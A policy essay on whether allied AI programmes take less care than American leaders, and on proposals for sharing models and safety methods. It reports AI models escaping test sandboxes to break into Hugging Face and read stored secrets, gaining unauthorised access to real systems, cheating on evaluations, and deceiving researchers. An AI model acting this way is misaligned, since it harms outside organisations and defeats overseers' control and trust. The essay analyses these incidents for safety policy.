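By late 2026, an ally that did not want to rely on American AI could use European models such as Mistral's Large 4 or Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. Independent reviewers rate the safety practices of Mistral and the Chinese developers well below those of the best American companies. But the year's most serious known accidents involved American models, so the ratings alone are not enough to judge which programmes are more dangerous.

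### Reasons to expect less care

A developer trying to catch up may cut corners to save time. Formal models of racing predict this mainly where losing would be very damaging, but Britain cut corners at Windscale even though it was catching up with an ally. Inexperience can also contribute to accidents, as it probably did in France's Béryl nuclear test.

Safety testing is a heavier burden for a small company, because many tests cost about the same whatever the developer's size. If a thorough testing programme needed 50 specialists, they would make up a sixth of a research team of 300, roughly the size of Mistral's, but only a fortieth of a team of 2,000.

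Governments may also loosen their rules to help a national company. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy unsuccessfully opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. This was two and a half years before the American cut-off, so a government can want lighter rules for a local company without provocation from Washington.

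Publishing a model's weights creates a risk even if the developer has been careful. Anthropic responded to the Amazon jailbreak by adding a new classifier for every Fable 5 user, but a developer that has published its weights can only release a safer model and hope that people switch to it. Anyone who prefers the old model can keep it and train away its safeguards.

### Reasons to expect more

An ally's programme might also be more careful than a private company's. If taxpayers fund it, parliaments and auditors can ask how it tests its models. If its main purpose is to run public services, reliability may matter more than being first.

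In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue for a partnership of middle-sized economies that would pool their computing power and researchers. They argue that a country using someone else's model has no say in how the developer trains it, including whether training rewards honesty. A partnership of democracies could make those choices itself and might put trustworthiness ahead of speed, though they concede that it would not do so automatically. The accident at Windscale, a British nuclear site, supports their caution, since a public authority ran the site and the prime minister still withheld the accident report.

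Stricter law is the most concrete of these advantages, because the EU already has such a law. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses "systemic risk", and requires the model's developer to assess and reduce that risk, even if the weights are open. Mistral's Large 4 probably exceeds this threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,800 chips for about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. If each chip averaged 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a plausible rate for recent hardware, the total was about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

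South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold for similar duties ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Few Korean models are likely to reach it. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on cooperation and has no penalties.

### Ratings and promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, giving each an overall score on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used an independent panel of reviewers.

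| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in London | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
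| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Mistral came last, which is the best direct evidence that independent programmes take less care. Yet xAI, an American company with far more money and computing power, scored only 0.32 points above Mistral and 2.01 below Anthropic. A company's priorities seem to matter at least as much as its resources or its country.

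The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so Mistral may have got no credit for some of the testing it does. Some indicators also concern extreme dangers that are less pressing for a model well behind the frontier. Neither point fully explains Mistral's F for current harms, where both Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-. The grades came out three months before Large 4, and Mistral had no earlier grades for comparison.

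The index leaves out Cohere, Canada's main developer, and every Korean and Japanese company. Their public promises give some idea of their approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral, Cohere and the Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics joined the leading American developers in promising to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks that would make a company hold back a model. Naver published its framework that June and promised to reassess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their capabilities grew sixfold. Cohere published one in early 2025 that focused on harms it could already observe in business use, such as insecure code, and gave less attention to catastrophic ones.

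Cohere's narrower focus is defensible for a company that sells modest models to businesses. The same is true of many Japanese developers. NTT's Tsuzumi 2, released in October 2025, can run on a single processor, and a model of that size has little chance of carrying out a major cyberattack by itself. These companies would need stricter tests if they tried to build frontier models, but their current frameworks are weak evidence of whether they would adopt such tests.

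According to the European Commission, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as have Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

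Mistral signed but still received an F for its safety framework. Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. Recalling an open-weight model could stop new official downloads but could not retrieve the copies people already had.

### Kimi K3

The safety of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, matters to any ally that turns to it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the British and American institutes published on 23 July 2026, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations.

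The assessment shows that Kimi K3's safeguards were inadequate, but not how much better the American models' safeguards were, because the testers ran those models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have.

Kimi K3 was also less able to do harm than the best American models. In tests on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models succeeded in six and seven. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the simulated network had no defenders.

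TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights. Criminals can now use the model whether or not any allied government does, so an ally that adopts it adds little to that danger. The greater concern for the ally is how the model behaves on the ally's own systems. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for users when instructions are ambiguous, and advises them to set explicit limits. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can learn to contain a model on its own computers without having built it. A ministry that switched from a hosted American model would have to take over much of the supplier's filtering and monitoring.

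### The leaders' own accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its best models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was sealed. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, states that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool OpenAI used to detect intruders.

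Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski think this distracts from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They say the models pursued the goal they had been given, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. OpenAI had also had a warning in June, when, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the American evaluator METR reported that one of the same models cheated so much on tests that METR could not measure its abilities reliably.

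Anthropic then searched its own records of cyber tests, about 141,000 transcripts, and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. The partner's environments were connected to the internet by mistake, while the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

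Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Several leading companies had made the same basic mistake, which suggests that experience and money had not given them good containment. Mistral and Cohere have not reported anything comparable, but this does not show that they are safer. Their models are less able to break out of a test, and a smaller company may not have the means to search hundreds of millions of transcripts.

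The British AI Security Institute, a public body whose main purpose is safety, also had an accident after taking a risk much like the companies'. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

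### Outside checks and a cancelled release

The leading companies let outsiders examine them more than most companies do. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. The four participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could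 have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much fuller access for its second review, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

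OpenAI provided the clearest example of restraint when it confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model fell short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in testing it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

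OpenAI could cancel a release more easily than a follower could. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. Mistral, which releases one large model a year and has investors to satisfy, would find it much harder. The leaders had also weakened their commitments to hold back. According to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

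The evidence supports a limited version of the claim about independent programmes. Mistral publishes much less about safety than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and has probably done less. The leaders have better procedures but handle more dangerous models, and in 2026 their procedures did not keep up with those models.

### Keeping models from British testers

Withholding models can weaken safety work even if no ally builds its own, because allied specialists test the leader's models. The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and other countries, including the United States, use its testing software. But it has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on developers' goodwill. Even when developers provide a model, they do not tell the institute's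 researchers how they trained it, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on 1 September. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan's (2026) *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic appeared to have complied, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the company's reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 were unconfirmed.

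The White House was officially asking for a delay, but the delay could easily have prevented British testers from examining models before release. The voluntary preview in the June executive order lasts 30 days. If American agencies used all 30 days and the company then released the model on schedule, British testers would get access no sooner than customers.

Some overlap between testers is useful. Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws, American testers find 80, and British testers working independently would find half of the remaining 20. Ten flaws would remain at release if both tested the model, compared with 20 if only the Americans did. The benefit would be smaller if both institutes tended to miss the same flaws. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis.

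American non-profits can fill part of the gap. On 9 September, the day it published its report on the four incidents, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an evaluator that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Such access helps the public learn about the models, but not an allied government that wants to check them with its own staff and share the results with its intelligence agencies.

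The White House dropped its request after 17 days. American developers could again give the institute early access, according to an 11 October report in the *Telegraph*, which Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). That access could be revoked as easily as before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now want the institute to rely less on testing before release, do more research on verification, and help British companies that check AI systems.

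### Did the cut-off change allied safety policy?

Some politicians used the June cut-off to argue that safety had received too much attention. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said national security was now more about "code than cannons". He criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, according to Nolan. Within days, ministers answered questions about the cut-off in the House of Lords. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister pointing to the £1.1 billion hardware plan, which includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. On regulation, the minister said only that the government was helping existing regulators take account of AI.

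Neither statement marks a change of policy. Tugendhat was out of office, and Britain had relied on its existing regulators for years. Britain had also moved away from the language of safety well before the cut-off, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The EU had also begun to retreat before the cut-off, when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

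Later developments mostly suggest the opposite. The Commission's powers over the most advanced models took effect on schedule in August, seven weeks after the cut-off. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that in October the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and for international regulation. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to ask for international rules that might bind it.

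The effect of the cut-off is hard to isolate because the Hugging Face break-in followed about five weeks later and gave every government a new reason to worry about safety. Without the break-in, Tugendhat's view might have gained more support. Comparing ministers' speeches from the spring with those from the weeks between the two events would show whether the cut-off had begun to shift the debate.

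Budgets would be better evidence than speeches of whether Britain is trading safety for capability. Its 2025 plan for the AI testing industry included an £11 million innovation fund, one-hundredth the size of the hardware plan. That ratio overstates the imbalance, because the AI Security Institute has its own budget and chips cost far more than testers. A much clearer sign would be a cut to the institute's funding in the next spending round while funding for chips kept rising.

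Dependence on American models could also weaken allied safety policy. IPPR warns that Britain may become unable to regulate an increasingly dangerous technology on its own terms. A second supplier could reduce that dependence and make strict regulation easier, even if that supplier had a worse safety record.

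## Proposals for sharing that would give allies less reason to race

Besides finding a second supplier, an ally could reduce its dependence on American goodwill by negotiating a better arrangement with the United States or with other allies. Some proposals would guarantee allies the use of American models, and others would give them access in return for restraint. Allies could also build a model together without the United States, or the leader could share only its safety methods.

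| Arrangement | What the ally receives | What it gives up | Who could end it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed hosted access | Use of the best American models on agreed terms | Perhaps some freedom to trade with China | The United States | At once if the service stops, but only through testing if it gets worse |
| Chips in return for regulation | Advanced AI chips | Freedom to train frontier models without oversight | The states that export chips | Chip tracking and audits |
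| American-led joint project | Use of a shared model, possibly with a copy of the weights | Money and, in time, any separate frontier programme | The United States | Reports to members on each training run |
| Joint project without the United States | Use of a model it partly owns | Money, computing power and some control | Other members, or the United States by withholding chips | Members' own staff inside the project |
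| Shared safety methods | Tests, incident reports and advice on containment | Little, except its own findings | Nobody, for methods already shared | With difficulty, because a developer can hide an incident |

### Guaranteed access to American models

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, on 15 June 2026, three days after the export order on Anthropic's models. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders promised closer coordination on AI but were still discussing the scheme when the summit ended. President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to the G7 Research Group. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, which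 probably made the scheme much less urgent.

An exemption would have restored access but left Washington free to cancel it. Woodward and Rogoyski want standing assurances like those governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies. Under their proposal, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, make exceptions for them and offer a remedy if it broke the terms. Woodward and Rogoyski also propose "fallback purchase rights", which would presumably let an ally buy a substitute if the service stopped.

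Allies would probably have to offer something in return for access. According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called at Evian for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules. Members would get structured access to advanced models, but the coalition would also control the chip trade to exclude adversaries, so an ally that joined might have to give up sales to China.

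Any such guarantee is weak because one president's promise does not bind the next. Even a signed agreement may contain an escape clause, as the 2004 agreement on GPS and Galileo did for national security. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies tie their access to AI to things the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, so that it would risk losing them if it broke the agreement. American developers also have a commercial interest in serving allies, since they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but the June order overrode that interest.

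A guarantee would be harder to abandon if Congress approved it, and a notice period would reduce the damage if the guarantee ended. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply in June, whereas a year's notice would let a ministry move its work to another model. But a government that thought a model was dangerous would be unwilling to wait a year.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that, in emergencies, developers keep serving allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders when other users lose access. Lutnick made a similar exception on 26 June for approved American organisations. He could probably have added ENISA to his list without a new law. That would have protected the allied users with the strongest claim to access, and the government could still have stopped general access.

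Disputes would still arise over who qualified. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle them, because existing export-control bodies have many members, decide by consensus and are slow to update their lists.

A guarantee would also need to cover quality, because a supplier could keep the service running but provide a weaker model or delay the newest one. An ally could check for a weaker model by running a secret set of tasks every month. With 400 tasks, a fall in the success rate from 70 to 60 per cent would be about three times the normal chance variation, so the ally could be fairly confident that the service had changed. With only 50 tasks, the same fall could easily be chance. Delays are easier to see, but an ally could complain about them only if the agreement set a deadline for providing each new model.

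### Access in return for restraint

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes two versions of this bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. One, the Secure Chips Agreement, is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the best AI chips to any country that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. A country could comply by requiring its developers to report frontier training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect model weights from theft and let outsiders test the models.

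The Secure Chips Agreement would reward an ally for regulating its developers, whereas the 1958 American law reserved the most useful nuclear help for an ally that had already built its own weapons. But a well-regulated ally could still train a frontier model, so the agreement would do more to make the ally run its own programme carefully than to prevent it from having one.

Chips are a good means of enforcement for two reasons. They soon become outdated, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long, and few companies can supply them. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that the main group of nuclear suppliers controls.

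To detect cheating, he would start with a registry of who owns each advanced chip, and inspectors would later check random samples. Suppose a country had secretly removed 5 per cent of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. If inspectors looked for 60 chips chosen at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also show where the chip is. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 9,000 kilometres away would take at least 90 milliseconds. A smuggler could not shorten that time without extracting the chip's secret key.

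Some of these controls might make allies more anxious. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless another party kept renewing a digital certificate. If the United States issued the certificates, an ally that had built a data centre to avoid being cut off could be cut off anyway. Another option is to require several parties' approval before a large training run can start. This would treat allies more equally if it also covered American data centres, but Washington is unlikely to give other countries a veto over its own companies.

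Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that paid more received more technology and earlier access. The computing centres would be in the United States, and the American government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others. Members could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could run copies under supervision.

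The partnership would get priority for new chips, and might eventually buy all of them. Companies and allied governments would then have to bring their frontier programmes into the partnership. Belfield thinks this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, which would relieve the pressure to race but concentrate a great deal of power. He considers the partnership safer than a purely private or purely American project, but less feasible than either.

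American officials would also worry about spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who joined the Manhattan Project through Britain. Belfield replies that several of the other atomic spies were American and that the United States already trusts close allies with highly sensitive intelligence. American agencies would run security at the computing centres.

That is a reasonable answer if allies use the models remotely, but copies of the weights are harder to protect. If each site had a 5 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, ten sites would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one theft. Yet allies need copies to protect themselves from a cut-off. Sharing the previous generation's weights, much as in Stafford and Trager's deal, would be a sensible compromise, because the theft of an older model would do less harm.

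### A joint project without the United States

Belfield thinks allies excluded from an American project might threaten to build a frontier model themselves, mainly to win a place in it. He considers this second-best, partly because East Asian allies depend on American military protection. By contrast, the Oxford Martin School's blueprint for multinational AI development treats a project without the United States as the main plan. It argues that middle-sized economies must otherwise choose between depending on foreign AI and being weak without it.

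The proposed partnership would have a few core research centres, fewer than it has member states, and could also use computing power elsewhere. Members would contribute money, equipment, data or staff. Sweden, for example, could offer researchers, finance and low-carbon electricity. Appointed managers would run the project day to day, and member governments would oversee them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later.

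The Oxford Martin School's proposal would guarantee members access, but it leaves the founders to decide whether to publish the models, license copies or run them centrally. That decision would determine how independent each member became, since only a member with its own copy could keep using the models if the partnership collapsed.

No member could be fully independent of the United States, because the blueprint assumes that American companies will keep selling chips to the partnership. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing power, and they expect the gap to remain substantial until at least 2030.

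Proponents hope distributed training will make better use of Europe's existing resources. Processors normally exchange results at almost every step of training, so they need to be close together. Some newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites and would let several countries work on one model without building a single enormous data centre. But developers have not yet demonstrated the most promising methods at the scale of the largest frontier models.

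Even if it worked, the partnership might add another competitor to the race. Most members cannot afford to build their own frontier models, so a joint programme is more likely to be an additional one than a replacement for several national ones. Supporters could argue that one joint programme is better than several national ones, which would be persuasive if the members were otherwise going to build their own.

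The case for the partnership therefore depends on it behaving differently from existing developers. The Oxford Martin School argues that it would not have to chase short-term profits, and that its members could use their expertise to negotiate international rules. It might also attract researchers who want to work more responsibly, which could push other developers to improve. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that members could influence the pace of development.

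These are real advantages, but the blueprint also warns that time is running out and that latecomers risk lasting weakness. Governments that joined for that reason would find it hard to slow down. They could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start which test results would stop a training run or a release, and by giving someone other than the project's managers the power to enforce this.

### Sharing only safety methods

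A leader could also help allies make their own systems safer without giving them a frontier model. The closest nuclear precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered both countries. American officials could explain the basic idea publicly without revealing how their warheads worked.

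In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compared that decision with later American choices about helping China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics. A foreign engineer may need only a general description to copy a simple device, but sharing a complex one often requires specialists from both countries to work closely together, which is much easier when they already know and trust each other. If the complex device is built deep into a warhead, their discussions could reveal how the weapon is designed.

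By this reasoning, basic advice on containing AI models should be easy to share. A developer could learn to check that its test environments are cut off from the internet without seeing anyone else's model. Advice on training a model to be honest is more like the complex locks. An outside team might need to know how another developer trained its model, and it would need the same knowledge to build a competitor.

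Some safety tools can increase capability even without such details. Engineers can use automatically scored hacking exercises to measure how dangerous a model is, but they can also use them to train the model to hack better by rewarding each success. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China than to cooperate on technical matters.

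The United States can reasonably share more with allies. Its testers could give allied institutes the results of dangerous exercises but keep the exercises on secure computers. The British and American institutes have already assessed a Chinese model together, so they have some of the trust that Ding considers important.

Incident reporting would be the hardest part to enforce, because a developer might not know about an incident or might choose not to report it. Anthropic, for example, missed one of its four cases in its first search. An agreement could require developers to keep test records for a fixed period and let outside reviewers search them.

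Sharing safety methods would do little to reduce an ally's wish for its own model, since the ally would still depend on American suppliers for the best models. If the ally built its own anyway, a company like Mistral could use the shared methods to avoid some known mistakes and would not have to pay for every test itself.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

Governments had made more progress on safety commitments than on access. On 9 November, after talks in Paris with about 50 participants, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They promised outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Call as weak.

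The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by calling for AI that is "widely available to all", but it does not guarantee access to any particular model. The United States did not sign, so the Call places no limit on American export controls. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but they would still have to obey an American order to cut off foreign users.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, who became prime minister after the June cut-off, proposed a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but does not include guaranteed access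 for allies.

Britain could still try to add the guarantee before the G20 summit. The United States, which would have to agree to it, is a G20 member, but so are China and Russia. A promise limited to American allies would be easier to negotiate in the G7 or directly with Washington.
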